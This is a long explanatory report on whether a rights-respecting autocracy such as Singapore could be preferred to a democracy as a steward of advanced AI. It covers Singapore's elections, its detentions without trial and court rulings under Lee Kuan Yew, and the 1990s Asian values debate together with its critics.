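# Rights-respecting autocracy and the Asian values debate

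## The question and the terms it uses

A rights-respecting autocracy is a state whose people cannot in practice remove their rulers through a fair election, but whose government honours most of their other rights. Singapore is the standard example. In the 1990s its former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew and other Asian leaders defended strong government on the ground that Asian societies rank order, family and community above individual liberty. The dispute that followed is the Asian values debate, and the economist Amartya Sen was among Lee's best-known critics. Since 2024 the old dispute has had a new use. Many people who write on AI policy want democracies to control the most advanced AI systems, and one reason they give is that democracies protect rights. That reason invites the following argument:

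1. Democracies are to be preferred as AI stewards because they protect rights.
2. State S, an autocracy, has a better rights record than state D, a democracy.
3. So, on that ground, S is to be preferred to D as an AI steward.

This is the comparison argument. An AI steward is a state that controls the development or use of the most capable AI systems, with effects beyond its borders. A state's rights record is how far it has in fact respected and protected the rights of people under its power over a stated period. The conclusion concerns only two particular states, so it could hold for Singapore and one badly run democracy even if autocracies in general are far worse than democracies. It also holds only "on that ground", so there may be other reasons to prefer D.

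### Protection and fair procedure

Philosophers defend democracy by pointing to its results, the fairness of its procedure, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls the first justification instrumental and the second intrinsic.

Some arguments for democracy appeal to its results. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a government in which everyone shares power has to consider the rights and interests of more people than a monarchy or an aristocracy does. Later writers, including Thomas Christiano, point to a strong correlation between well-functioning democratic institutions and the protection of fair trial, bodily integrity, free association and free expression. The encyclopedia also cites the history of African Americans, who obtained many more benefits from the state once they regained the vote in 1965. Richard Arneson goes further than most in holding that only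 its results can justify a distribution of political power. He also holds that one person's power over another must be justified in terms of the interests or rights of the person subject to it.

The argument from procedure starts from the fact that people who share a society disagree about how to run it. Anyone who insists on having his own way is in effect claiming to be dictator. Peter Singer described democracy as a fair compromise among these claims, in which everyone gives up the same amount and gets an equal say. Niko Kolodny adds that the power to use force usually determines who gets the other powers, so people who hold more of it have higher status than others.

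The comparison argument challenges only those who prefer democracy at least partly for its results. Protection of rights is a result, and the idea of autocracy does not rule out that S protects rights more than D does. Someone who prefers democracies for their fair procedure can accept all of step 2 without changing their view, because good treatment by the rulers of S does not give the people of S an equal say. Most theorists give some weight to results, but they usually have another reason to prefer democracy that the argument does not affect in practice. Arneson's view relies on results alone.

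The appeal to procedure also has gaps. Some philosophers value collective self-determination, the right of a people to organise itself by its own principles, and several of them think a people could exercise that right by choosing undemocratic institutions. An AI steward also affects people in third countries, who vote in neither S nor D. The encyclopedia separates the justification of democracy from its authority, meaning a duty to obey its decisions, and treats the question of who belongs in the deciding group as a further problem. A fair election in D may give its government authority over its own citizens, but it is much less clear what authority that government gains over anyone else.

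### Autocracies and kinds of rights

In this report, an autocracy is a state whose rulers cannot in practice lose office through a fair election, whether or not it holds elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 35 are "closed", with no multiparty elections for the executive, and 57 are "electoral". Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026), which uses the same classification, defines an electoral autocracy as a state whose citizens may choose their government at multiparty elections but lack some of the freedoms, such as expression and association, that would make the choice meaningful.

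Two narrower terms cut across that division. A developmental autocracy justifies its rule by economic growth and public services, and largely delivers both. A rights-respecting autocracy honours most rights other than political rights. A government that raises incomes for decades while jailing its critics is developmental but not rights-respecting.

Whether a state honours "most rights" depends on which rights one means. Four kinds matter here. The examples are Singaporean and come from the *BTI 2026 Country Report Singapore* (2026), part of an expert assessment of 137 countries by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

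- **Physical integrity rights** are rights not to be killed, tortured, made to disappear or imprisoned for one's politics. Singapore's Internal Security Act allows detention without trial under orders that the government can renew every two years. Past governments used it against opposition activists.
- **Civil liberties** are freedoms of expression, belief, assembly and association, together with due process and personal autonomy. In November 2020 the authorities charged the activist Jolovan Wham with unlawful assembly because he had briefly held up a smiley face outside a police station. They later withdrew the charge.
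- **Political rights** are rights to vote, stand for office, organise opposition and replace the government. Before the presidential election of 2017 the government restricted candidacy to members of the Malay community. Only one candidate qualified, and no vote took place.
- **Socio-economic rights** are claims to goods such as housing, schooling, health care and clean water. Everyone in Singapore has access to sanitation and a water source.

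Published indices do not follow these distinctions exactly. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom worldwide, scores political rights and civil liberties separately in *Singapore* (2026), and it includes protection from the illegitimate use of physical force under civil liberties. Singapore scores 29 out of 60 for civil liberties, which is reason enough not to assume that it meets the definition of a rights-respecting autocracy.

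The death penalty is harder to categorize. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) records nine executions in Singapore in 2024, eight of them for drug trafficking. Someone who thinks every execution violates the right not to be killed will rate Singapore's physical integrity record worse than someone who counts only killings outside the law.

A similar choice affects step 2 of the comparison argument. If the rights record includes political rights, an autocracy starts with a deficit that its other conduct has to make up. Leaving them out makes step 2 easier to satisfy, but the comparison then omits the rights that separate S from D.

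### Singapore's political system

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959, six years before the city became a separate state. Voters elect a single-chamber parliament, voting is compulsory, and the prime minister and cabinet make all the key decisions. At the election of 3 May 2025 the PAP took 65.6 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats, according to International IDEA's *Singapore* (2025). The Workers' Party, the main opposition, kept its 10 seats. It was the PAP's fourteenth victory in a row. Reuters' *As PAP triumphs again in Singapore, Workers' Party emerges as main opposition* (2025) treated the victory as a foregone conclusion and the size of the new prime minister Lawrence Wong's mandate as the open question.

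The Bertelsmann Stiftung judges elections to be generally free of fraud but not fair, and its report lists many advantages for the ruling PAP. The government draws constituency boundaries in its own favour, the campaign lasts nine days, and the mainstream media lean towards the PAP. The department that runs elections is under the prime minister's office. In many constituencies voters choose a whole team of candidates, so a well-known minister can help lesser-known colleagues win seats against opponents whom few voters recognise. PAP politicians have also used defamation suits to bankrupt members of the opposition.

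The recent experience of Pritam Singh, the Workers' Party leader, gives an idea of how much room an opposition has in Singapore. In February 2025 a court found him guilty of lying to a parliamentary committee, a charge he denied. The fine was too small to disqualify him from parliament, and that May his party won nearly 60 per cent of the vote in his constituency. After he lost his appeal, Prime Minister Wong removed him in January 2026 as Leader of the Opposition, a post that brings staff, an extra allowance and confidential government briefings. Neither the constitution nor parliament's standing orders provide for the post, so the prime minister decides who holds it, according to Deccan Herald's *Singapore's opposition retains Pritam Singh as party chief despite court conviction*. Wong invited the party to nominate somebody else. It refused, arguing that other Westminster systems fix the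 title by law and do not leave it to the government of the day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore Workers’ Party rejects leader of opposition role* (2026). The party later voted to keep Singh as its chief.

PAP leaders openly defend this arrangement by pointing to its results, as leaders of developmental autocracies typically do. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister from 2004 to 2024, told a party conference in December 2014 that checks and balances could lead to "gridlock", and cited the PAP's record in government as proof that a dominant party works better.

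### Why some scholars avoid the word

Many political scientists would still not call Singapore an autocracy. Tan and Preece (2022), in *Democratic backsliding in illiberal Singapore*, call it an "illiberal democracy" and a "hybrid regime", even though they find that the media and civil society have become less able to hold the government to account. The case for such terms is that opposition parties compete, win seats and keep them, and the count is honest. "Autocracy" also groups Singapore with North Korea, and it clashes with how Singaporeans see their own state. The political scientist Chong (2021) notes in *Democracy, Singapore-Style* that they normally think of the state's moral legitimacy in democratic terms, which the national pledge also uses.

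Chong found that almost every index gave Singapore a different label. It was an "anocracy" (a mixture of democratic and autocratic traits) in the Polity dataset, a "moderate autocracy" for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a "hybrid regime" for International IDEA and a "flawed democracy" for the Economist Intelligence Unit.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each index measures. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) ranks Singapore 68th, three places above the bottom of the "flawed democracy" group. Singapore had the same rank in the 2025 edition, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). The index's overall score includes both the functioning of government, where Singapore gets 7.14 out of 10, and the electoral process, where it gets 5.33, so an efficient civil service raises a country's democracy score. Nord and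 colleagues give more weight to whether elections are free and fair, and they classify Singapore as an electoral autocracy. Singapore is not among the 21 countries they place in a "grey zone" because they are too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence.

Chong reads the evidence as showing that Singapore is at best a borderline democracy. He cites a common basic standard for democracy, which is whether a free and fair election can bring a peaceful change of government. The definition of autocracy given above follows that standard, and Singapore meets the definition because its unfair elections protect the incumbents. This classification is still open to doubt, because the PAP has won a majority of seats at every election since independence and nobody has seen what it would do after a defeat.

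The choice of label affects D as much as S. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes India and the Philippines as flawed democracies, while V-Dem classes them as electoral autocracies. Each index puts Singapore and India in the same class, so the pair cannot serve as an example of the comparison argument when only one index is used. Singapore and the United States can serve as an example under V-Dem's labels, because Nord and colleagues still class the United States as an electoral democracy, though no longer as a liberal one.

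### Present conduct, future conduct and culture

Praise for Singapore's treatment of its people often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the state respects rights now. Laws, court cases, prison figures and surveys can confirm or refute it. Step 2 of the comparison argument requires only this claim.

Another claim is that the state will go on respecting these rights. Good conduct in the past is some evidence for this, but a right can last a long time merely because successive rulers have not wanted to violate it. A right is secure if the state would still honour it were the ruler to change or to want something different. The handover from Lee Hsien Loong to Lawrence Wong in May 2024 went smoothly, but it was a planned transfer between colleagues in the same party, so it is little evidence of what a ruler with other aims could do with the Internal Security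 Act.

The remaining claim, known as the Asian values thesis, is that Singapore's culture makes some rights less important there. It combines a claim about what people in Asia believe with a moral claim about what follows from those beliefs. A survey could settle at most the first. The thesis also affects how to judge Singapore's record, since a restriction on speech counts less against its government if free speech matters less there.

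Singapore's law on homosexuality shows why the three should be judged separately. In 2022 Singapore improved its record on personal autonomy by repealing Section 377A of its penal code, which had made sex between men a crime. At the same time, the government moved to protect the definition of marriage as a union of a man and a woman from court challenges. Any further change would then depend on a parliament that the PAP dominates. The government's stated reason for siding with religious conservatives on homosexuality is that most Singaporeans are conservative. A person can welcome the repeal, doubt that a court would defend the next such freedom, and deny that majority opinion is a reason to withhold it.

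## Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, 1959–1990

Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister in June 1959, when Britain gave Singapore control of its internal affairs, and held the office until November 1990. In those years Singapore joined Malaysia in September 1963, separated from it in August 1965, and grew from a port city with large slums into one of the richest economies in Asia. Lee's government also detained hundreds of people without trial, several for more than fifteen years.

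### How the developmental autocracy worked

The new government set up the Housing and Development Board in 1960. The board built flats in large estates and from 1964 sold them on 99-year leases. The state got land cheaply because the Land Acquisition Act of 1966 let it force private owners to sell, later often at well below the market price. Malaysia's constitution contained a right to property, but Singapore left it out at independence, so owners could not challenge the price on constitutional grounds.

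Most buyers of public flats paid from compulsory savings. The Central Provident Fund began in 1955 as a colonial pension scheme, with worker and employer each paying in 5 per cent of the wage. By 1984 each paid 25 per cent. From 1968 members could spend their balances on a public flat. The fund put most of its money into government bonds, which gave the state a steady source of long-term credit.

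Jobs came largely from foreign companies. Singapore lost its Malaysian hinterland in 1965, and in 1968 Britain announced that it would close its military bases, which accounted for about a fifth of the economy. The Economic Development Board, founded in 1961, offered manufacturers tax holidays and prepared industrial land. Labour laws of 1968 limited bonuses and paid leave, and took dismissals, transfers and promotions out of collective bargaining. Singapore had 116 strikes in 1961 and none in 1969, by which time the government had detained many of the union leaders who might have called them.

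Investors also found an administration that did not ask for bribes. Under the Prevention of Corruption Act of 1960, a court could count an official's unexplained wealth as evidence against him, and Lee raised the pay of ministers and senior officials in steps so they had less reason to take money. Investigators also investigated members of the cabinet. Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, killed himself in December 1986 while they were examining bribery allegations against him. Judges applied English law in commercial disputes, and for most of the period the loser could appeal to the Privy Council in London, over which Lee had no influence.

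Rounded figures for the start and end of Lee's time in office show how much living conditions improved. The first census figure for home ownership is from 1970.

| | Start | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, in US dollars of the time | 430 (1960) | 11,900 |
| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 65 (1960) | 75 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 35 (1960) | 7 |
| Share of people living in public housing | 9% (1960) | 87% |
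| Share of households owning their home | 29% (1970) | 88% |

Income per head, adjusted for inflation, was about six times as high in 1990 as in 1960. But Singapore was already richer than most of its neighbours in 1959, and infant mortality had fallen by more than half during the last decade of British rule. Public housing "owners" hold leases from the state and must follow its rules on resale. Still, the gains reached nearly the whole population, and few governments of the period did better on socio-economic rights. Whether authoritarian rule caused the growth is a separate question, which Sen later pressed.

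### What happened to opponents

The PAP came close to losing power early on. It won 43 of 51 seats in 1959, but its left wing, which had much of the trade union support, broke away in July 1961 to form the Barisan Sosialis (Socialist Front). This left the PAP with a majority of one, which it soon lost.

On 2 February 1963 the police arrested 113 people in Operation Coldstore, among them Barisan leaders, trade unionists and students. The Internal Security Council, which had British, Malayan and Singaporean members, had approved the operation. Officials said it forestalled a communist conspiracy to use Singapore as a base for violence and to wreck the coming merger with Malaysia. Lim Chin Siong, the Barisan's secretary-general and a co-founder of the PAP, remained in detention until 1969. In the September 1963 election the Barisan still won 13 seats to the PAP's 37. Its members later boycotted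 parliament and gave up their seats, and from 1968 to 1981 the PAP held every seat.

Chia Thye Poh was 22 when he won one of those 13 seats with 56 per cent of the vote. The government detained him in October 1966 under the Internal Security Act (ISA), which it had taken over from Malaysia, and accused him of pro-communist activity and trying to foment revolution. It never charged him. He could probably have left prison much earlier by renouncing violence and the Communist Party, but he refused because he thought this would imply he had supported them. In May 1989, after more than 22 years, the government moved him to a form of house arrest on the island of Sentosa. Human Rights Watch (1990) described him as "one of the world's longest-serving political prisoners". The last restrictions on him ended in 1998.

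The government used licences and share ownership to control newspapers. In May 1971 it detained four senior staff of the Chinese-language daily *Nanyang Siang Pau*, whom it accused of stirring up communal feeling. The Newspaper and Printing Presses Act of 1974 required every paper to renew its licence yearly and to issue special "management shares". These shares carry 200 times the normal vote on staff appointments, and only holders approved by the government may own them. From 1986 ministers could also cut the circulation of foreign publications they judged to be meddling in domestic politics. By 1989 the restrictions covered *Asiaweek*, the *Far Eastern Economic Review* and the *Asian Wall Street Journal*. Human Rights Watch reported that in December 1989 the government brought criminal contempt charges against the *Journal*'s editor, publishers, printers and distributors. The paper had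 published a statement by the president of its parent company regretting that Lee had won a libel suit against the *Review*.

Lee also sued opposition politicians, including J. B. Jeyaretnam of the Workers' Party, who in 1981 became the first opposition member of parliament since the 1960s. Jeyaretnam owed Lee 130,000 Singapore dollars in damages for a 1976 election speech and another 260,000 for remarks at a 1988 rally. Between the two speeches, a court convicted Jeyaretnam over his party's accounts, and he lost his seat and then his right to practise law. In October 1988 the Privy Council restored that right and found that he had suffered a grievous injustice. His conviction stood because the appeal did not cover it and the government refused to pardon him.

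Operation Spectrum followed a sharp fall in the PAP's vote at the 1984 election. The Internal Security Department arrested 16 people on 21 May 1987 and six more on 20 June. Most were English-educated, and they included Catholic lay workers, lawyers and people from the theatre. The government accused them of a "Marxist conspiracy to subvert the existing social and political system". *Chng Suan Tze v Minister of Home Affairs* (1988), a judgment of the Singapore Court of Appeal, reproduces the detailed allegations. The government alleged that the lawyer Teo Soh Lung had helped Marxists infiltrate the Workers' Party and had used the Law Society as a "political pressure group". It also alleged that Chng Suan Tze had used a drama group to arouse disaffection, and that an earlier group of hers had put on plays which "exaggerated the plight of the poor". Nearly everything in these allegations would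 have been lawful without the alleged Marxist purpose. The most serious evidence came from Vincent Cheng, whom the government called a central figure. While in detention, he said on television that he was building a network that would begin with peaceful protests and might end in rioting and bloodshed.

None of the 22 stood trial. An advisory board, which hears detainees' representations, did not recommend releasing any of the four whose cases later reached the Court of Appeal. The government had nonetheless released all but one of the detainees by the end of 1987, but it restricted their travel and the organisations they could join.

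### Chng Suan Tze and the amendments of 1989

On 18 April 1988 nine former detainees issued a joint statement denying any conspiracy. They said they had been forced to make their televised confessions and alleged ill-treatment that in some cases amounted to torture. The next day the government re-arrested the eight who were still in Singapore. It argued that people who claimed to have done nothing wrong, "or worse if they truly believe" it, would probably resume their activities. By that reasoning, a detainee who protested his innocence gave the government a reason to detain him again. The government then announced that the eight had reaffirmed their confessions in sworn declarations. In hers, Teo Soh Lung said that her earlier statements were accurate but added that she had not been aware of playing any part in a Marxist conspiracy. The authorities also arrested two lawyers who had acted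 for the detainees.

Four of the eight, Chng, Teo Soh Lung, Kevin de Souza and Wong Souk Yee, applied for habeas corpus, an order that makes the state justify a detention to a judge or free the prisoner. The main dispute was over section 8 of the ISA, which provides for detention "if the President is satisfied" that it is necessary to stop a person from endangering Singapore's security. The president acts on the cabinet's advice, so in practice the cabinet decides. The government's lawyers argued for a subjective test, which bars courts from asking whether the president had good reason to be satisfied. A Singapore court had adopted that reading on 13 July 1971 in the case of Lee Mau Seng, one of the men detained from *Nanyang Siang Pau*. The detainees' lawyers wanted an objective test, under which the government would have to show a court facts that justified the decision.

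The High Court sided with the government. On 8 December 1988 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered the release of all four, but on a narrow point of evidence. The state had to prove that the president had been satisfied, and its only witness, a senior civil servant, gave hearsay evidence about the president's state of mind.

The narrow point had already settled the appeals, so the rest of the judgment was not strictly binding on later courts. The Singapore Court of Appeal still considered the subjective test, because the lawyers had argued it fully and the question was important. It rejected the test, writing, "All power has legal limits." English courts had since disowned the wartime decisions on which the test rested. It reasoned that a power of detention that no court could check would be arbitrary in practice, and so would conflict with Article 12 of the constitution,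 which guarantees equality before the law. The court also found that the ISA contained no clause that kept the courts out, and that the executive's accountability to parliament was no substitute for review by a judge.

The claim was also modest. The government alone would still decide whether national security required a detention, and no judge would have decided afresh whether Teo Soh Lung was a conspirator. A court could ask whether ministers had really acted on security grounds, whether the matters they relied on fell within the purposes of the ISA, and whether the decision was irrational or the procedure improper.

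Even so, the government moved at once to reverse the judgment. It re-arrested the four as soon as they were released. Teo Soh Lung's new detention order was dated the day of the judgment and rested on the same grounds and allegations as the 1987 order, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Teo Soh Lung v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (1990). She applied for habeas corpus again on 13 December. Three days later the government introduced two bills, which parliament passed on 25 January 1989.

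The amendments removed the supports of the 1988 judgment one by one:

- Article 149 of the constitution already allowed security laws to override three of the fundamental liberties. Parliament added two more, one of them the guarantee of equality on which the judges had relied.
- A new section 8B of the ISA returned the law on judicial review to its state on 13 July 1971, the day of the Lee Mau Seng decision. It also barred the courts from reviewing anything except compliance with the Act's own procedures.
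- Section 8C ended appeals to the Privy Council in ISA cases.
- Section 8D applied these rules to proceedings that had already begun, including Teo Soh Lung's.

She lost in the High Court in April 1989. The judge held that under the restored law a court could not examine even an allegation that the government had acted in bad faith. Her lawyers also invoked an Indian doctrine that lets judges strike down a constitutional amendment that destroys the constitution's basic structure, but the High Court rejected it. The Court of Appeal, with the same three judges who had sat in 1988, dismissed her appeal in April 1990 and left open whether the doctrine could ever apply in Singapore. She and Vincent Cheng, the last of the 22 still in prison, were released that June.

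The wider protection against arbitrary detention that the judges had described lasted about seven weeks. The government ended it lawfully. It released the four as ordered before arresting them again, and parliament followed the procedure for amending the constitution. Legislatures in democracies also overturn judgments, and Britain's can do so by a simple majority. In Singapore, a constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of a single chamber, but the PAP had won 80 of its 81 seats the previous September, and ministers had no reason to expect voters to punish them for the change. The two-thirds rule therefore protected detainees' rights only as long as the cabinet chose to leave the law alone.

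The government recognised that a minister might misuse the power. The Straits Times (1989) reported that Goh Chok Tong, then Lee's deputy and later his successor, wanted another political body to judge security cases. In 1991 a constitutional change gave an elected president a veto over continued detention, but only where the advisory board had recommended release. The veto would not have helped the four appellants, because the board had not recommended releasing any of them.

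The amendments applied only to the ISA, and the 1988 reasoning survived outside it. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2015) quoted that reasoning with approval in a case about detention under a different statute, and remarked that it was "not new law".

### The government's defence and the historians

Lee's government justified detention without trial by pointing to the dangers it faced. The Malayan Communist Party fought an insurgency in Malaya from 1948 to 1960, and in Singapore it worked through trade unions and Chinese-language schools, where strikes and protests turned into deadly riots in 1955 and 1956. Fighting between Malays and Chinese killed 36 people in 1964. Indonesia, which opposed the creation of Malaysia, sent saboteurs, whose bomb in an office building killed three people in March 1965. Singapore was small, took much of its water from Malaysia and had few troops of its own. Ministers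 argued that such a state could not safely wait for a conspirator to commit a crime, and that a public trial would expose informers and frighten witnesses.

This remained the official position long after 1990. When Malaysia announced in 2011 that it would repeal its own ISA, Singapore's home affairs minister Teo Chee Hean (2011) defended the law as "a shield we need" against threats that could do "serious and possibly permanent harm". He also pointed out that the British had introduced preventive detention. Lee Hsien Loong, then trade minister, made a different argument in Washington in 1989, telling his American hosts to "leave well alone" countries that were making progress and to respect "the freely expressed choice of the people" where they had elected their government. That appeal to consent is hard to accept in full, because the government had detained leading opponents and decided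 who could run a newspaper.

The argument from danger is stronger, but it fits some of the detentions much better than others. In 1963 the insurgency was a recent memory and the Communist Party still had an underground organisation in Singapore. Chin Peng, the party's leader, wrote in his memoirs that Coldstore had shattered it. Kumar Ramakrishna, a Singaporean historian of security policy, defends the operation with evidence of this kind. Thum Ping Tjin and other historians have instead concluded from the British archives that the Barisan was pursuing power by constitutional means and that Lee wanted his rivals removed before an election. Some British officials suspected the same at the time. Lord Selkirk, Britain's commissioner in Singapore, wrote in October 1962 that Lee was probably attracted by the idea of destroying his political opponents, although Selkirk came to support the arrests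 after a revolt in nearby Brunei that December.

Both accounts may be partly right, because the police could have broken up a real network and also locked up politicians who did not belong to it. The detainees had no trials, which would have tested the evidence against each of them. The existence of a communist underground in 1963 does not show that any particular detainee was part of it, and it is an even weaker reason for keeping Chia Thye Poh in prison until 1989.

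Operation Spectrum has fewer defenders. By 1987 the communist insurgency was almost over, and the historian C. M. Turnbull concluded that the government never proved the alleged conspiracy. Some PAP politicians also had doubts. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, later a PAP minister and then president, said in 2001 that from what he knew of them, most of the detainees were social activists who were not out to subvert the system. S. Dhanabalan, who was in the cabinet that made the arrests, left it in 1992. Goh later disclosed that Dhanabalan had been uncomfortable with how the government handled the affair.

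## The Asian values thesis and its first Asian critics, 1991–1996

On 9 January 1989 President Wee Kim Wee told Singapore's parliament that citizens were taking on "a more Westernised, individualistic, and self-centred outlook on life". Sixteen days later the same parliament stopped the courts from reviewing security detentions. Goh Chok Tong had raised the worry about values the previous October, when he proposed a "national ideology" to halt a drift towards individualism that he thought would harm growth and social cohesion. A committee under Lee Hsien Loong consulted ethnic and religious groups and drafted five values, which the government published in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Shared Values* (1991). Parliament adopted them, with two changes, on 15 January 1991:

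- The nation's interests come ahead of any one community's, and society's ahead of a person's own.
- Society is built on the family.
- The community respects individuals and helps those in need.
- People settle their differences by seeking consensus and avoid conflict.
- Different races and religions live together in harmony.

Both changes were made to meet objections from members of parliament, according to Singapore's National Library Board (2004). The draft had offered the individual only "regard", and some members feared that stressing the nation so heavily would stifle people. It had also asked for consensus instead of "contention", which some thought would rule out dissent. The committee left democracy off the list because it wanted to cover only relations between the individual and society. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Singapore Sets Values as Moral Anchor* that schools teach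 the values but parliament did not make them enforceable law.

Other Asian leaders were making similar arguments to foreign audiences. In September 1991 Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister of Malaysia from 1981 to 2003, asked the United Nations General Assembly why new democracies could not reject parts of Western practice, such as carrying guns and disregarding marriage. Yash Ghai, a law professor in Hong Kong, attributed the new confidence to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of East Asia, according to the Carnegie Council's *Refocusing the Human Rights Debate in East Asia* (1995). The best-known defenders of the thesis were Lee Kuan Yew and two Singaporean diplomats, Bilahari Kausikan and Kishore Mahbubani. EPPC's *Not Decadent Beyond Repair*, a 1994 American essay, called them the "Singapore School".

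The dispute became a diplomatic one in 1993. Asian governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April to prepare for that June's World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. They adopted the Bangkok Declaration, which the United Nations published as the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993). Asian non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had met in Bangkok the week before and issued a rival text, the *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993).

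Defenders of Asian values made four claims in these years: that Asian culture ranks community above the individual, that development must come before liberty, that sovereignty bars outside judgement, and that good government matters more than how people choose it. Each claim depends on its own premises, so a critic can refute one without refuting the others.

### Community above the individual

The argument from culture has a factual premise, that people in Asia put family and community above the individual, and a moral premise, that a society's laws should follow its members' values. Its conclusion is that Asian governments may restrict individuals more than Western governments may.

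Lee defended the claim of fact in *Culture Is Destiny*, an interview that the American journalist Fareed Zakaria published in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 1994. Lee said that people in the East see the individual "in the context of his family", and that their governments do not try to provide what a family provides better. As an example, he said that police in Singapore can order a urine test for anyone who seems to be under the influence of drugs, and that those who fail go straight for treatment. In America, he said, that would count as an invasion of the individual's rights.

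Lee's version was more limited than the phrase "Asian values" suggests. He denied that there was an Asian model "as such", and by East Asians he meant the people of Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam. He also treated order as a means to freedom, wanting a well-ordered society "so that everybody can have maximum enjoyment of his freedoms". A Western liberal could share that aim and disagree only about how much restriction it requires. Lee also said that peoples who had evolved apart differed genetically as well as in their values, but he gave little evidence for this beyond comparing East Asians with Native Americans.

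In other 1990s interviews, collected in Noema's *The Sage of Singapore*, Lee credited "the primacy of group interests over individual interests" with helping East Asia catch up economically. He added that the same Confucian tradition had decayed into nepotism and corruption in mainland China. If so, the tradition alone cannot explain Singapore's success.

Kim Dae-jung, South Korea's most famous dissident, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that November. South Korean intelligence agents had kidnapped him in Tokyo in 1973, and a military court had sentenced him to death in 1980. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) first disputed Lee's claim that East Asian governments leave the family alone. South Korean households had to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings to receive government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum, spitting and littering. Kim also thought that industrial life was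 making East Asians more individualistic, as it had made Westerners. The Singapore government's own reason for the Shared Values supports him, since Goh and Wee both said that Singaporeans' values were changing. A defender can reply that the old values are worth keeping anyway, but would then be recommending values to Singaporeans instead of describing the ones they hold.

Kim then argued that Asia had democratic ideas of its own. The Chinese philosopher Mencius taught that heaven gives a king a mandate to govern well, and that the people may overthrow him if he does not. Mencius taught this almost two thousand years before John Locke based government on a contract that the people could withdraw. China and Korea chose officials by examination, and boards of censors rebuked emperors. Tonghak, a Korean religion whose followers led a peasant revolt in 1894, taught that "man is heaven".

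Kim's history is too kind in places. He praised the Qin dynasty for fair treatment under law, though most historians remember it for harsh punishments. A right to overthrow a wicked king is also not the same as a right to vote, and Kim called the electoral system Europe's greatest accomplishment. But he only needed to show that democracy was not too foreign to work in Asia. He pointed out that Singapore had also imported its market economy and had prospered with it.

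Lee and Kim even quoted the same Confucian maxim, which advises people to cultivate themselves, order their families and govern the country, so that there is peace under heaven. Lee took it as a lesson in self-reliance, and Kim as a statement of rulers' duties. At the end of the interview, Zakaria suggested that people who look to a complex culture to explain a success find what they want. He noted that Max Weber and other scholars had once blamed Confucianism for East Asia's poverty, and that others now credited it with the region's wealth.

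Asian traditions include much more than Confucianism. Mahathir led a country with a Muslim majority, and Ghai pointed out in Pravada's *Human Rights and Governance* that different religions enshrine different values, which makes it hard to base a common Asian bill of rights on them. In an essay published in 1991, Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of Burma's democratic opposition, cited the ten traditional duties of a Buddhist king, the last of which forbids him to oppose the will of the people. She also observed that a government that rejects democracy as foreign claims the sole right to define the national culture.

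Burma's people had given their view at the election of May 1990, when Aung San Suu Kyi's party won about four-fifths of the seats. The army ignored the result and kept her under house arrest. Aung San Suu Kyi (1994) argued in *Empowerment for a Culture of Peace and Development* that authoritarian governments resist reform in the name of culture and stability, and that growth is not development unless ordinary people gain power over their own lives. Corazon Aquino, the former president of the Philippines, read the address for her in Manila.

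The NGOs in Bangkok also charged that rulers were speaking for peoples they had not consulted. More than 100 NGOs attended the governments' meeting. Walsh (1993), in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, written for an Australian aid council, thought the NGOs' unanimous support for international standards undermined the governments' claim to represent Asia. Nobody had elected the NGOs either, so their presence proved only that Asians disagreed with one another, but that is enough to refute any claim about what "Asians" as a whole believe. Kausikan later conceded the point, describing his own view as "only one Asian point of view".

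Surveys offered little help at the time. Kausikan recommended a 1994 study by David Hitchcock, a former American official, who asked professionals in East Asia and the United States which values mattered most to them. The East Asians chose an orderly society far more often than the Americans did, but Hitchcock questioned only a small number of people, mostly from elites. Even if a better survey had found that most Singaporeans rank order above free speech, that would not entitle the state to imprison Singaporeans who disagree, such as Chia Thye Poh, whom government ministers had detained.

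### Development before liberty

Governments made a separate argument from poverty:

1. People who lack food, schooling and work can make little use of civil and political rights.
2. Ending poverty takes stability and discipline, which those rights tend to disrupt.
3. So a poor country should put growth first and extend these rights later.

Liu Huaqiu, who led China's delegation in Vienna, said that where poverty is common "priority should be given to economic development". Singapore's foreign minister, Wong Kan Seng, called growth the necessary foundation of any system that claims to advance human dignity. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights and the Asian Perspective* (1997) records both statements. In Bangkok, S. Wiryono, the leader of the Indonesian delegation, asked how people could express opinions freely if they were illiterate, or join a union if they had no job.

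Wiryono's questions apply only to rights that people need some means to exercise. A ban on torture or detention without trial protects people whether or not they can read. The argument is therefore no objection to physical integrity rights, and only a weak one to the right to a fair trial.

The NGOs attacked the idea that the two kinds of rights compete. Clarence Dias, a lawyer based in New York, warned that people told to take bread now and freedom later might end up with neither. A group that helped survivors of political violence said that fear and repression keep countries poor by encouraging corruption and waste. Cecilia Jimenez, of a Philippine human rights alliance, agreed that development is a right, but objected that governments used it to justify curbing trade unions to attract industry. Singapore's labour laws of 1968 are an example of this policy, and the country's later growth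 is the best evidence against the view that such a policy always keeps a country poor.

The Bangkok Declaration, which the governments signed, does not make the argument. It calls for "equal emphasis" on all categories of human rights. It comes closest to the argument in a line of the preamble, which expresses the belief that economic and social progress helps democracy and human rights to grow.

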